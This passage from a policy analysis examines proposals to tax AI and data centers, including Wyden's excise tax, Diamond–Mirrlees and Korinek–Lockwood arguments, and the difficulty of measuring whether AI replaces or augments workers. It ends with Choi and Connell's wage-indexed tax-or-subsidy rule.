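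One of the three tax breaks is full expensing, which saves a company $210,000 on $1 million of servers at the 21 percent corporate rate. If the company had to spread the deductions over the standard five-year schedule, the saving would be worth about $193,000 in today's money at 5 percent interest. The company would lose about 1.7 percent of the servers' price, close to the 2 percent that Korean firms lost in 2018. New data centers could also no longer raise money from opportunity zone funds, which get tax relief for investing in poor areas. The rents they pay to real estate investment trusts would no longer qualify for favorable tax treatment.

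The excise tax would take a "low single-digit" percentage of what data center operators earn from their American facilities. The operator is generally the company that runs the facility and can sell its services. Wyden's staff would exempt internet infrastructure, small local operators that don't sell to the largest cloud companies, and small corporate IT departments. For all but the largest companies, they would also reduce the tax by the share of equipment installed before 2024. An operator with $1 million of equipment from 2023 and $4 million from 2025 would pay 20 percent less.

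A tax on sales of computing power would miss companies that use their own data centers, because no sale takes place. For the biggest operators and customers, officials would therefore estimate minimum sales from the data center's costs and tax that amount if it was higher than actual sales. The estimate would include part of the cost of buildings and equipment, yearly expenses such as rent, wages and electricity, and a profit margin. For example, if the formula counts $1.5 billion a year for equipment and $500 million for expenses, and adds a 20 percent margin, the estimated sales are $2.4 billion. A 3 percent tax on that amount is $72 million.

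Because the formula includes wages, it creates a new tax on human labor, even though the policy is supposed to help workers. If the data center hires a technician for $100,000, its estimated sales rise by $120,000 and its tax by $3,600. The effect is small because data centers employ few people.

The definition covers any facility that mainly contains equipment for processing, storing or transmitting digital information, so a company that streams films would owe the tax, as would one that runs AI agents. A university that owned a supercomputer but sold no computing time would probably owe nothing, because it would have no sales and would be too small for the estimate. If it rented the same computing power from a large cloud company, it would probably bear part of the tax through a higher price.

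The exemption for IT departments comes closest to separating AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them. It applies only to companies that own the servers to serve their workforce and don't sell AI or cloud services. An insurer's servers clearly serve its workforce if they help clerks check claims, but if they process claims without clerks, officials could argue that they serve customers instead. Wyden's staff probably wrote the condition with ordinary office computing in mind, and it would matter only for small server rooms.

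Wyden's staff expect construction to continue despite the tax, and he would prioritize spending the money on people harmed by AI. The tax is therefore better suited to raising revenue than to discouraging employers from replacing workers. The proposal leaves open how to treat foreign data centers that serve American customers, although it would tax services from data centers in space.

### Why economists would spare business inputs

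In 1971, Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees proved that, under strict conditions, a government should not tax sales between firms, even if it can raise money only through taxes that distort what people buy and how much they work. Economists call this the production efficiency result. For the result to hold, the government must be able to set a suitable tax on each thing households buy and each kind of work they sell. Firms must compete, and the government must tax away any profit they earn above the normal return. Production must not cause harm that firms don't pay for, such as pollution.

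The proof starts with a tax on inputs that makes firms produce less than they could with the same labor and materials. If the government removes the tax, firms can produce more. The government can adjust its other taxes to keep consumer prices and take-home pay where they were, so nobody is worse off. It can then use the extra output to cut a tax on something everyone buys, which makes people better off, so the tax on inputs cannot be part of the best tax system.

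A tax on inputs also accumulates when several firms in a supply chain owe it. Suppose a chip supplier, a cloud company and an AI company each do $100 worth of work toward an AI service that handles claims for an insurer. The insurer adds $100 of its own costs and charges its customers $400. The government then adds a 10 percent tax to every sale between firms, and each firm passes it on.

| Seller | Cost before its own tax | Tax on the sale | Price |
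|---|---|---|---|
| Chip supplier | $100.00 | $10.00 | $110.00 |
| Cloud company | $210.00 | $21.00 | $231.00 |
| AI company | $331.00 | $33.10 | $364.10 |
| Insurer | $464.10 | None | $464.10 |

The tax comes to $64.10, more than a fifth of the $300 worth of work behind the AI service, because each firm pays tax on earlier firms' work and on the tax already charged. If the cloud company and the AI company merged, one fewer sale would be taxed and the total would fall to $41, although the same machines would do the same work. Michel (2026) makes this objection to compute taxes in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, and calls the result a hidden tax that depends on the number of production stages.

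How much a tax accumulates depends on how often it applies. Albrecht writes that a 10 percent tariff on car parts becomes a 30 percent tax on the finished car. A tax that applies only once cannot grow this way if firms merely pass on the cost. In the example, a 10 percent tax on chips alone would raise the price of insurance by 2.5 percent. Wyden's tax would usually apply once to each data center service, although it could accumulate with other AI taxes. If Congress passed both a 3 percent data center tax and Casar's 3 percent tax on AI sales, a service with $100 of cloud computing and $100 of the AI company's own work would include about $9 in tax, or 4.5 percent.

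If clerks could handle the same claims for $340, the insurer would choose the AI for $300 without the tax. With the tax, the AI would cost $364.10, so the insurer would keep its clerks and use $40 more of society's resources. A 16 percent tax on the insurance itself would raise the same $64 and let the insurer choose the cheaper method. Many supporters of an automation tax want the insurer to keep its clerks, so they see the extra $40 as the price of a benefit. Under the Diamond–Mirrlees approach, the insurer would switch to the AI and the government would help the clerks through other taxes and benefits.

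### Korinek and Lockwood's two stages

Korinek and Lockwood apply this result to AI. In their first stage, AI reduces the importance of human labor, but people still do most of the consuming. Governments should then tax AI services that households buy and generally spare the chips, robots and data centers that produce them. They compare a compute tax with taxing steel during the industrial revolution. (Korinek is an unpaid member of an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic, which had no input into the analysis.)

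Their main tax in this stage is on consumption. A constant consumption tax of 25 percent has the same effect as a 20 percent tax on wages and on the wealth people already own, since someone with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods and pay $20 in tax. The owner of an AI company would pay the tax when spending the profits. Investors would still earn the full normal return on new data centers, so the tax wouldn't discourage them from building more.

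In the second stage, AI systems control most of the economy's capital and reinvest nearly everything they produce. A consumption tax would then raise little because people would consume only a small share of output. Korinek and Lockwood would have the government take part of the AI systems' accumulated resources each year, much as a forester harvests part of a growing forest. If *K* is this year's capital, *g* is its growth factor after the AI systems' own spending, and τ is the tax rate, the division is:

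people receive τ*gK*; the AI systems keep (1 − τ)*gK*

A higher tax gives people more now but leaves less capital to grow. In the simplest version, the best rate is τ = 1 − β, where β is how much people value consumption next year relative to the same consumption this year. With β at 0.96, the rate is 4 percent. If 100 units of capital grew to 120, people would receive 4.8 and the AI systems would keep 115.2. Under different assumptions about how willing people are to postpone consumption, the rate rises to about 11 percent. The rate doesn't depend on how many workers the AI systems replaced, because this part of the model has no workers.

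In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Matthew Weinzierl (2025) of Harvard Business School doubts that taxing capital in the second stage needs such an unusual justification. He notes that most countries already tax dividends, capital gains and corporate profits. He argues that these taxes can make people see the economic system as legitimate, and that this may be worth some lost investment. He also asks why AI systems beyond human control would let anyone tax them. His legitimacy argument would also apply before the second stage, but it supports taxing owners of capital in general rather than owners of computing power.

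### Final use, business use and mixed use

Under Korinek and Lockwood's first-stage rule, officials ask who bought the AI instead of what it did to workers. These questions have different answers:

| Buyer | AI that replaces a worker | AI that helps a worker |
|---|---|---|
| Business | An insurer replaces claims clerks: no tax | An engineer finds faults faster: no tax |
| Household | A family uses AI instead of hiring an accountant: tax | A piano student uses AI to practice between lessons with a teacher: tax |

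The rule gives the accountant some protection, but only if the accountant's fee is tax-free. A general consumption tax would apply to both options, so the family would choose whichever was cheaper before tax.

Many people also use the same AI account for work and personal tasks. Suppose a freelance designer pays $20 a month for a chatbot and a 10 percent tax adds $2. Under a typical value-added tax (VAT), a registered business can reclaim the tax on the share of a purchase that it uses for taxable sales. If half her use is for clients, she can reclaim $1. Officials could check this properly only by reading her conversations, so they would probably accept any plausible share. Each claim is small, but millions of people have such accounts.

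The government could instead exempt every account in a company's name and tax every personal account. Korinek and Lockwood want simple rules for separating intermediate from final use, and providers could apply this one without looking at what anyone typed. But it would classify some uses wrongly. An employee who used a personal account for work would pay the tax, and a business owner who planned a holiday on the company account would not.

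A supplier further up the chain cannot distinguish final use from business use. A cloud company that rents servers to an AI company doesn't know whether the servers will be used to answer students' questions or process insurance claims. A tax on final use therefore has to apply at the last sale. A tax on chips, data centers or electricity would always fall on some business use unless the government later refunded it.

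Existing VATs don't exempt all business use, either. European Union countries generally exempt insurance from VAT, so insurers usually can't reclaim the VAT on their purchases. At a 20 percent rate, an insurer that bought a $15 million AI service to replace its clerks would pay $3 million in VAT, but it pays no VAT on the clerks' wages. The $3 million is twice what it would owe under Weinberg's 10 percent surcharge. The insurer would pay the same VAT on AI that helped its clerks, and could avoid much of it by having its own staff build the software. Extending a VAT to AI would spare business inputs only if the government also changed rules like these.

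### What other researchers and critics would tax

Pascual Restrepo, who helped propose the tax on automated tasks, is also skeptical of a compute tax. Albrecht quotes him asking the Wall Street Journal, "Why do you want to increase the cost of all of that?" His skepticism is consistent with his own proposal, which would not tax machines that are much cheaper than people. A compute tax would fall on those machines as well as on so-so automation.

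Michel adds that the tax would raise too little money, and that workers would bear much of it through lower investment and wages. He cites a projection of $1.4 trillion in AI spending next year. If spending didn't fall, a 3 percent tax on that amount would raise $42 billion, a little over 2 percent of payroll tax revenue. That could pay for a substantial program for displaced workers, but it couldn't replace a large loss of payroll tax revenue.

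Michel's evidence on wages is weaker. He cites a review in which a 1 percent increase in capital per worker comes with a wage increase of roughly 3 percent. In a standard model where capital earns a third of all income, wages would rise by only about a third of a percent. More equipment has usually helped workers, as Michel says, but averages for all equipment don't show whether AI will do the same.

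The libertarian Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* argues that governments tax cigarettes to reduce smoking, but that computing also supports useful work such as medical research and translation. It adds that AI can replace one worker while helping another, and that these effects change over time. The foundation expects the costs of slowing AI to far exceed the benefits but gives no estimate. A tax of a few percent would probably slow AI only slightly. If tax reform becomes necessary, the foundation considers taxes on final consumption or changes to profit taxes more workable.

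Elena Patel and Aparna Mathur reviewed the competing proposals in Brookings' *Taxing artificial intelligence* (2026). In her August article with Gordon, Patel favors stronger taxes on capital income over a special AI tax. She and Gordon cite research by Karen Dynan, Douglas Elmendorf and Louise Sheiner, in which AI reduces projected federal debt in 2056 by 39 to 49 percentage points of national output, though debt still reaches at least 126 percent. The reduction is largest when workers lose their jobs to AI and the gains go to the wealthy. If the government taxed those gains at ordinary rates, debt would fall below today's level of 101 percent. This is a good argument for taxing income to replace lost revenue, but such a tax wouldn't give an insurer any particular reason to keep its clerks.

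Faivre and Cen are more favorable to AI taxes, which they think could discourage harm, share AI's costs and gains more evenly, and pay for regulators. They want each tax to match a particular harm, and they treat lost payroll revenue separately from the burden that data centers place on local water and electricity supplies. A tax on electricity use would reward efficiency, while a tax on reserved capacity would encourage data centers to predict their demand better. Ohio already requires large data centers to pay for at least 85 percent of their contracted capacity for up to 12 years, even if they use less.

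Such charges don't conflict with the Diamond–Mirrlees result, because they make firms pay for costs they impose on others. That could justify an electricity tax even if AI never replaced any workers. Faivre and Cen also argue that taxing measurable activities avoids disputes over the definition of AI. This works for electricity, since a search engine strains the grid just as an AI model does, but it doesn't help a legislature that wants to tax only the displacement of workers.

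### When taxing inputs can be justified

The Diamond–Mirrlees answer to displacement depends on the government being able to compensate those who lose. Suppose replacing the clerks makes policyholders and AI companies $140 better off and costs the clerks $100. If the government can transfer money at little cost, it should allow the change and give the clerks $100 of the gain. But if each dollar that reaches them costs $1.50 in total, because the taxes discourage work and some money goes to the wrong people, full compensation costs $150. That exceeds the $140 gain, so preventing the change may be better.

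Real governments are closer to the second case. They tax a clerk and a nurse who each earn $50,000 under the same schedule, even if AI has hurt only the clerk. The robot tax models of Guerreiro and colleagues depend on this inability to tax the two workers differently. Korinek and Stiglitz similarly find that when redistribution is costly, a government should give up some production efficiency to discourage technology that replaces labor. Korinek and Lockwood accept this argument and extend it to compute and token taxes.

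The argument supports taxing technology that replaces workers, but a compute tax also falls on technology that makes them more valuable. If half of all computing raised clerks' pay and half lowered it, taxing all of it might not help clerks. To justify a compute tax with this argument, a government would need evidence that computing, on balance, hurts the workers the tax is meant to protect.

The efficiency result also fails if companies keep profits that the government could tax without discouraging investment. Korinek and Lockwood find that if officials can't separate these profits from the normal return, the best tax on both is higher than the best tax on the normal return alone. Ramzanali cites calculations that put 2025 federal tax rates at 7.9 percent for Alphabet, 3.6 percent for Meta, 2.4 percent for Microsoft and 1.4 percent for Amazon, against a statutory rate of 21 percent. These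 low rates overstate how much profit permanently escapes tax, because the companies are deducting huge investments immediately, which only delays some of the tax.

Wyden's excise tax would be a crude way to tax those profits, because it falls on sales. Suppose two data center operators each sell $100 million of services, but one makes a profit of $40 million and the other $2 million. If they couldn't raise their prices, a 3 percent tax would take $3 million from each, which is less than a tenth of the first company's profit but more than all of the second's. Ending full expensing for data centers wouldn't target high profits any better, because the amount a company lost would depend on how much it invests, not on how much it earns. A higher tax on profits, with full deductions for investment, would take more from the first company without making new data centers less attractive to build.

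Korinek and Lockwood allow one more exception: if a government can't tax consumption enough, they would accept some tax on the normal return to capital as a second choice. This exception may already apply in the United States, which has no VAT or general sales tax at the national level. But it supports taxing capital income from every industry, including shops and railways, and gives no reason to single out data centers.

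## Attempts to measure which technology replaces workers

A government that wants to tax computing or robots for harming workers needs evidence of that harm. Researchers have looked for it by asking firms, reading patents and job descriptions, sorting records of AI conversations, and comparing employment at firms that did and did not adopt a machine. Any of these methods can produce a useful average, but a tax authority has to decide about a single purchase by a particular firm, usually within a year or so, and the firm will know how much tax it would owe under each possible decision.

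### Asking firms

In its 2019 Annual Business Survey, the US Census Bureau asked more than 300,000 firms about AI, robotics, dedicated equipment, specialized software and cloud computing. Adopters chose their reasons from a list that included automating workers' tasks, improving quality and expanding the range of products. They could choose several, so the same robot could count as both automation and quality improvement. *Automation and the Workforce* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) found that adopters produced 11.4 percent more per worker and paid out a smaller share of their income in wages, but reported limited or ambiguous effects on their number of workers.

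A later Census survey found a similar gap for AI. *Tracking Firm Use of AI in Real Time* (Bonney et al., 2024) reports that the share of firms using AI rose from 3.7 to 5.4 percent between September 2023 and February 2024. These firms often said that AI had taken over workers' tasks, but few said they had cut jobs because of it.

In Korean surveys, the share of firms that appear to replace labor with AI depends on whether the question is about tasks or staffing. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Labour Market in Korea* reports that 56.5 percent of firms that had adopted AI said it had replaced specific tasks, while 95.5 percent reported no change in the workforce of the department or team. A tax on firms whose AI had replaced a task would therefore reach more than half of adopters, while a tax on firms whose workforce had changed would reach fewer than one in twenty, including some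 that may have hired people.

Questions about headcount also miss people a firm would otherwise have hired. In case studies of finance and manufacturing in eight countries, 23 percent of firms told the OECD that AI had reduced jobs in the occupations it affected most. Most of these firms moved workers to other jobs or waited for them to leave. Firms often slowed hiring instead of cutting jobs, partly in case the AI didn't work.

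Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its Claude models, similarly describes few layoffs but less hiring. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the companies said they were hiring less because of AI, while only two described someone losing a job because their position was eliminated. One company cut the number of document reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90 percent. Anthropic was interviewing its own customers, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

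Even a firm that reports honestly may be unable to say whether a technology replaces or augments its workers. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) studied their own employer and found that output per person rose as AI agents spread through the company. Staff produced more code and closed more sales, while junior positions became a smaller share of technical hiring. The agents made existing employees more productive and may also have reduced demand for beginners, a combination that a firm could not report on a form that only let it choose "replaces" or "augments".

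### Reading patents and job descriptions

A patent describes what an invention does before any firm has bought it, so a classification based on patents wouldn't depend on the buyer's description of it. Michael Webb's *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market* (2020) uses a program to extract verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose, disease", from patent titles and look for similar pairs in official descriptions of each occupation's tasks. Occupations whose tasks overlap more with the patents are rated as more exposed. Webb tested the method on older technologies, including robots. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of exposure to robots was associated with a fall of 9 to 18 percent in an occupation's share of employment within its industry.

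This is good evidence that the overlap measures something real about robots. But the rule detects only that a patent and a worker's job involve the same activity. Software that diagnoses a disease could produce the same pair as software that helps a doctor diagnose it.

Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024), in *New Frontiers*, therefore make two comparisons. They count a patent as automation if its text resembles the tasks workers perform, and as augmentation if it resembles the products and services an occupation provides. Over several decades, automation patents reduced demand for the occupations they matched, while augmentation patents raised it and led to new kinds of work. The two kinds of patent also tended to match the same occupations, so electricians, for example, could match many of both. Researchers can use the method to tell which effect was stronger across hundreds of occupations,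 but a tax office would still have to decide how to treat a tool that counted as both automation and augmentation.

Classification errors would also lead a tax office to tax the wrong products. For *Benign Effects of Automation* (2023), Mann and Püttmann read 560 patents and marked those describing a device that carries out a process independently. They then trained a program on these labels to sort millions of other patents, and it agreed with the human readers about four times in five. Suppose a tax office used a program that was right 80 percent of the time on 100 products, 40 of which were automation. It would correctly tax 32 of the 40 and miss 8. It would also wrongly tax 12 of the other 60, so more than a quarter of the 44 taxed products would be there by mistake. Even a perfect program would pick out some devices that replace no one, such as pacemakers, which work independently but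 do a job no person did before.

Job descriptions raise a further difficulty because removing tasks from a job can move pay and employment in opposite directions. In the January edition of its Economic Index, a regular study of how people use Claude, Anthropic (2026) estimated the schooling each task requires and removed the tasks it saw Claude doing. This left travel agents with tasks that need less schooling, such as printing tickets rather than planning itineraries, while property managers kept negotiations but lost bookkeeping, which needs less. Under a theory by the economists Autor and Thompson, more people could then do the travel agents' work, so employment might rise and wages fall, while property managers might become fewer and better paid. A tax office that counted the tasks exposed to AI would put both occupations in the same category.

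### Sorting AI conversations

AI companies have a more direct record because they can see what a user asks for and how much of the work the user still does. The Economic Index uses a Claude model to sort each sampled conversation into one of five types.

| Type | What the user does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Directive | Hands over a task with little back-and-forth | Automation |
| Feedback loop | Hands over a task, then asks for changes to the result | Automation |
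| Task iteration | Works through the task together with Claude | Augmentation |
| Validation | Asks Claude for feedback on work | Augmentation |
| Learning | Asks for an explanation | Augmentation |

Feedback loops and task iteration are hard to distinguish, and a conversation about polishing an email could be classified as either. In the latest edition, published in June, Anthropic (2026) illustrates a feedback loop with a user who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. In the January edition, "edit", "rewrite" and "revise" are among the words most typical of task iteration.

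The shares of conversations labeled augmentation and automation have also shifted over time. On Claude.ai, the website that individuals use, augmentation made up 56 percent of conversations in January 2025 and automation 41 percent. Automation rose to about 49 percent by August, slightly ahead of augmentation, then fell to 45 percent by November. Anthropic suggests that new features, such as memory and file creation, may have encouraged people to work with Claude more collaboratively.

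Companies that build Claude into their own software connect to it through an application programming interface (API), often with no person in the conversation. In September 2025 Anthropic reported that 77 percent of this business use was automation, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. McMorrow would tax business use and exempt personal use, which would therefore catch more automation, at least as the index defines it.

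By February 2026, the automation share of API use had fallen sharply. Anthropic (2026) explains in its March edition that Claude Code, its tool for programmers, splits a job into smaller requests, which the classifier labels as separate tasks. PPC Land, a trade news site, attributes the drop to this kind of shift in classification. It seems unlikely that businesses had suddenly started working alongside the model. If a tax had depended on the label, many companies' bills would have changed because of how the software divided its requests.

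Whether work is classified as automated or augmented also depends on the product a person uses. In the June edition, the median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single human prompt. A freelance writer could do much the same work in both and be classified as augmented in chat but automated in Claude Code. Anthropic calls classifying Claude's work "a moving target".

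These labels describe the user, but the worker who is replaced may be someone else. In one of the companies Neely describes, executives started using AI to write their own database queries, and the company decided it no longer needed junior analysts. An executive who refines a query over several rounds is a clear case of augmentation, and the conversation doesn't show the effect on the analyst. The June edition finds that users stay more involved in tasks from better-paid occupations, taking 1.53 times as many turns as in tasks from the lowest-paid third. Anthropic considers this pattern closer to augmentation than displacement. That may be right for the user, but the pattern doesn't show how many such users the employer still needs.

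The June edition links the conversations of about 9,700 people to a survey and finds that those with more automated sessions were more optimistic about their pay and job security. The sample is limited to Claude users who chose to answer, and nearly a third of them work in computing or mathematics. Still, a tax that treated every automated conversation as a loss to a worker would fall on many people who think they are gaining from automation.

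### Comparing employment after adoption

The methods so far classify a technology by its purpose or its use. Economists can also measure what happens to jobs after firms adopt the technology, which comes closer to the definition of labor-replacing investment. Korea is a good test of how reliable this approach is because several teams have used the same government source, the Survey of Business Activities, which covers firms with at least 50 regular employees.

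The Bank of Korea study used 8,771 of these firms and found employment growth about 2 percent lower at firms that adopted robots. At firms with 300 or more employees, the gap was 4.2 percent, according to The Asia Business Daily. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence and Robots for Employment and Labor Productivity* (Park and Shin, 2025) found that robots raise employment. It used propensity score matching, which estimates from a firm's characteristics how likely it was to adopt a technology, then compares adopters with non-adopters that had about the same likelihood. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics on Employment and Wages* (Jeong and Jo, 2025) looked only at manufacturing and found that robots reduce employment and wages.

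Aum and Shin (2025), in *The Labor Market Impact of Digital Technologies*, compared regions instead of firms. They measured each region's exposure to AI between 2017 and 2019 as:

exposure = sum over industries of (industry's share of the region's jobs in 2016 × rise in the industry's national rate of AI use)

If finance employs 10 percent of a region's workers and AI use among financial firms rises by 5 percentage points nationally, finance adds half a percentage point to the region's exposure. Employment fell in the more exposed regions, mainly in services outside information technology.

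| Study | Comparison | Robots | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of Korea study | Adopters and other firms | Slower job growth | Faster job growth |
| Park and Shin | Adopters and similar firms | More jobs | More jobs |
| Jeong and Jo | Manufacturing firms | Fewer jobs, lower wages | More jobs, higher wages |
| Aum and Shin | More and less exposed regions | Not studied | Fewer jobs |

Some of the disagreement about robots probably comes from the choice of comparison firms. Companies that buy robots tend to be large and concentrated in a few industries, such as cars and electronics, so the estimated effect depends on which other companies are used to show what would have happened without robots. Jeong and Jo believe that Korean manufacturers use robots mainly to cut labor costs, in industries where further automation adds little, and call the result "so-so automation". In the Bank of Korea study,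 headcount at firms that adopted robots still grew by 0.9 percent on average, against 1.1 percent for all firms. A tax office that checked only whether headcount had fallen would have found that the average robot buyer had added workers.

The results for AI may conflict less than they appear to, because adopters may have grown by taking customers from rivals in the same region, as the table workshop did. None of the studies tests this directly. The regional estimate for AI is also imprecise, with a coefficient of −0.197, a standard error of 0.115, and a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.42 to slightly above zero.

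That small total also combines two much larger coefficients, −2.025 for people with at least some college education and +1.828 for those with less. People moving between regions may explain part of this offset. But if the estimates are even roughly right, AI hurt more educated Korean workers and helped less educated ones, and a tax based on total employment would capture almost none of either effect.

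### What happens when machines become cheaper

Firms that choose to adopt a machine differ from those that don't, so other researchers study firms that a government encouraged to invest. *New Evidence on the Effect of Technology on Employment and Skill Demand* (Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri, 2022) compares firms that received a Finnish subsidy for new manufacturing technology with similar firms that applied and didn't get it. Employment at the subsidized firms rose by about 23 percent, and the mix of skills hardly changed. The researchers concluded from the text of the applications that most firms wanted the machines so they could make new products.

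However, officials had selected these projects, and applicants had a reason to promise growth. The study therefore shows what happened when firms bought machines that a subsidy office had approved. Firms that wanted to run the same production line with fewer workers may not have applied.

*Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (Curtis et al., 2021) studies a broader incentive, American bonus depreciation. This is an immediate deduction like the German one described earlier, and it was worth most in industries that otherwise write off their equipment slowly. Using Census records of manufacturing plants, the paper compares those industries with others before and after the policy began in 2001. At the plants that gained most, investment rose by about 16 percent and employment by about 8 percent, but average pay did not rise. Cheaper equipment lowered the plants' costs, so they produced more and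 needed more people, especially production workers.

Based on this evidence, a legislature would class all manufacturing equipment as labor-augmenting and exempt it. The Korean credit cut is weak evidence for the opposite, since some firms that lost part of the credit hired more people. Bonus depreciation applied to nearly all equipment, including delivery trucks and ordinary tools, while Korea's list concentrated on automated production. The different results are consistent with the idea that automation equipment is worse for jobs than other equipment, but the countries and periods also differ, so the comparison is far from a test of it.

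### Estimating substitution for the whole economy

In *AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland working paper, Luduvice and Pinheiro (2026) study which kinds of capital replace which kinds of worker across the American economy. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms shift from one input to another when the first becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to the second. They call two inputs complements if the elasticity is below one and substitutes if it is above one.

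Their model combines inputs in stages. It first combines skilled workers, meaning those with a college degree, with equipment, then adds AI to that bundle, and finally adds workers without degrees. The economists chose the elasticities that best reproduced facts such as the ratio of skilled to unskilled pay, labor's share of income, and the returns on different kinds of capital.

| Inputs | Elasticity | Relationship |
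|---|---|---|
| Skilled labor and equipment | 0.24 | Strong complements |
| AI and the bundle of skilled labor and equipment | 0.89 | Weak complements |
| The whole skilled bundle, including AI, and workers without degrees | 2.7 | Substitutes |

An elasticity of 0.89 is close to one. If the price of AI halves relative to the price of skilled workers and equipment, firms use about 85 percent more AI relative to those inputs (2^0.89 ≈ 1.85), so their relative spending on AI falls by about 7 percent. If AI were a strong substitute for skilled workers, spending would shift toward AI.

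Luduvice and Pinheiro's evidence on AI itself is limited. No long record of AI investment exists, so they use computers and related hardware as a stand-in, and the conditions that identify AI's role begin only in 2013. Their preferred version of the model also assumes that AI never interacts directly with workers who lack degrees, so it can't detect a chatbot replacing a call center worker without a degree or making that worker better at the job.

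The effect of AI on workers varies even within the model. When the price of AI halves, output rises by 1 percent and the ratio of skilled to unskilled wages rises from 1.82 to 1.85. When firms instead rely on AI twice as heavily at the same price, output falls by 1.9 percent and the ratio falls to 1.73. A legislature could use such results to debate whether to tax AI at all, but not to decide which AI to tax, because the model has only one kind.

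### Why an average cannot classify one purchase

Suppose 100 insurers buy the same claims software. Sixty of them attract so much business that each adds five clerks, and the other 40 each cut five. The average effect is one extra clerk per insurer, so a tax office that relied on averages would label the software labor-augmenting and exempt all 100 insurers, including the 40 that cut jobs. If the proportions were reversed, it would tax all 100, including the 40 that hired.

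Ordinary changes in staffing can hide a machine's effect on employment at a single firm. Suppose a typical workshop's staff rises or falls by about 10 percent a year for other reasons. To detect an effect of 2 percent, the size found for Korean robots, a researcher would need roughly 200 adopters and 200 comparable workshops. With only one workshop in each group, chance alone would often produce a gap of 14 percent, and an effect would have to be about 28 percent or more to be distinguishable from chance.

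The averages also go out of date. Park and Shin found that robots and AI both immediately added temporary jobs, not permanent ones, so a tax office might reach a different conclusion after one year than after five. For 2018 to 2023, the OECD links older kinds of AI in Korea to slower growth in permanent full-time jobs, especially in manufacturing, but finds no such link for generative AI. The number of Korean firms using AI grew about two and a half times between 2017 and 2021, and the estimates from those years describe a small group of early adopters, who may differ from later ones.

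Curtis and colleagues published their results about ten years after their data ended. A tax office with the same delay would classify AI software only after most of it had gone out of use.

### How answers would change under a tax

US law bars the Census Bureau from sharing a firm's answers with the tax authority, so firms could mark "automating tasks" in 2019 without risk and had little to gain by lying. If that answer raised their tax, most would presumably mark "improving quality" instead, and that would often be true. According to Jeong and Jo, Korean manufacturers adopt robots partly to avoid unions, a motive no company would report on a tax return.

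Auditors could ask for the internal memo that justified a software purchase, but once firms knew this, they would stop mentioning job cuts in these memos and instead describe the software as support for staff.

Inventors could also word their patents to avoid the tax. A patent protects what is new about an invention, so a lawyer could usually change "without an operator" to "assisting an operator" in the description without losing much protection. Patents filed before the tax would not be affected, but each year they would cover fewer of the products on sale.

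AI conversations would be the easiest record to manipulate. If conversations labeled directive were taxed, an insurer could have its software send each claim in three messages, with a request for an explanation in between, and the same claim would count as collaboration. Anthropic analyzes anonymized conversations in groups and leaves out tasks with fewer than 15 observations, partly to protect users' privacy. A tax authority would have to give up that protection, because it would need each customer's records to assess the tax.

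Payroll records are harder to fake than motives or messages, although a firm can still delay job cuts until the measurement period ends. An estimate for a whole industry, such as insurance, is even harder to manipulate because no single insurer can change it much by misreporting. But this also means that an insurer can't lower its tax by keeping its clerks.

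## Tax rates that depend on how workers fare

Jonathan Choi of Washington University in St. Louis and Paul Connell of Wisconsin would tie the tax rate to national figures on pay and jobs, which a tax authority can see even when it can't tell how AI affected one insurer's clerks. According to the abstract of their 2026 paper, in TaxProf Blog's *Choi & Connell*, even the heads of the leading AI companies disagree about whether their products will replace workers or complement them. Yet most policies assume one answer. A ban on data centers makes sense if AI mostly replaces workers, and faster deductions for AI hardware make sense if it mostly helps them. Even the Reason Foundation, which rejects a compute tax, wants tax law to stay flexible rather than be designed for one outcome.

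### A tax that can become a subsidy

Choi and Connell extend a macroeconomic model of automation and use it to compare policies in two cases, one where AI on balance replaces labor and one where it complements labor. In an abstract from March, Choi (2026) traces the harm from automation to labor market frictions, which keep people from moving smoothly into new work. For example, a clerk dismissed by an insurer that adopts AI may need a year to retrain and may be unable to borrow against future pay in the meantime. The insurer ignores these costs when it buys AI, and a tax equal to them would correct this.

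The right size of that tax depends on which world the country is in, so Choi and Connell propose a rate that changes with real wages, meaning pay after inflation. The government would tax automation when real wages fall and subsidize it when they rise. The table shows the direction of their results:

| Policy | If AI mostly replaces workers | If AI mostly complements workers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tax | Gain | Large loss |
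| Fixed subsidy | Large loss | Gain |
| Rate that follows wages | Gain | Gain |

Of the policies compared, only the adaptive rate leaves people better off whether AI replaces workers or complements them, though it isn't necessarily the best policy in either case. Suppose a fixed tax would gain society 2 points if AI replaces workers and lose 3 if it complements them, while the adaptive rate would gain 1 point either way. The fixed tax is better than doing nothing if the chance of replacement is above 60 percent, and better than the adaptive rate if it is above 80 percent. The case for the adaptive rate therefore depends on how unsure the legislature is about which effect AI will have.

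Choi and Connell also appear to have changed their minds in proposing the adaptive rule. In March, they recommended a new tax on AI inference (the running of trained models) and ending the tax preference for capital over labor. They still want to end that preference, but now they would add a national sales tax on AI use with a rate that could go below zero. An independent labor-market body would adjust the rate according to the change in real wages or the unemployment that AI causes.

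A simple version of the wage rule would be:

tax rate = *k* × (*g*\* − *g*)

Here *g* is the growth of real wages, *g*\* is the growth at which the tax is zero, and *k* sets how strongly the rate responds. With *k* at 2 and *g*\* at zero, a 1 percent fall in wages produces a 2 percent tax, and a 1 percent rise produces a 2 percent subsidy. But real wages rise in most years even without AI. If they would normally have grown by 1.5 percent and AI reduced that to 0.5 percent, this rule would give a 1 percent subsidy to the technology that was slowing wage growth. Setting *g*\* at 1.5 percent would turn the subsidy into a 2 percent tax. Choosing *g*\* means estimating how wages would have grown without AI, which is the same kind of question that a tax office cannot answer for a single firm.

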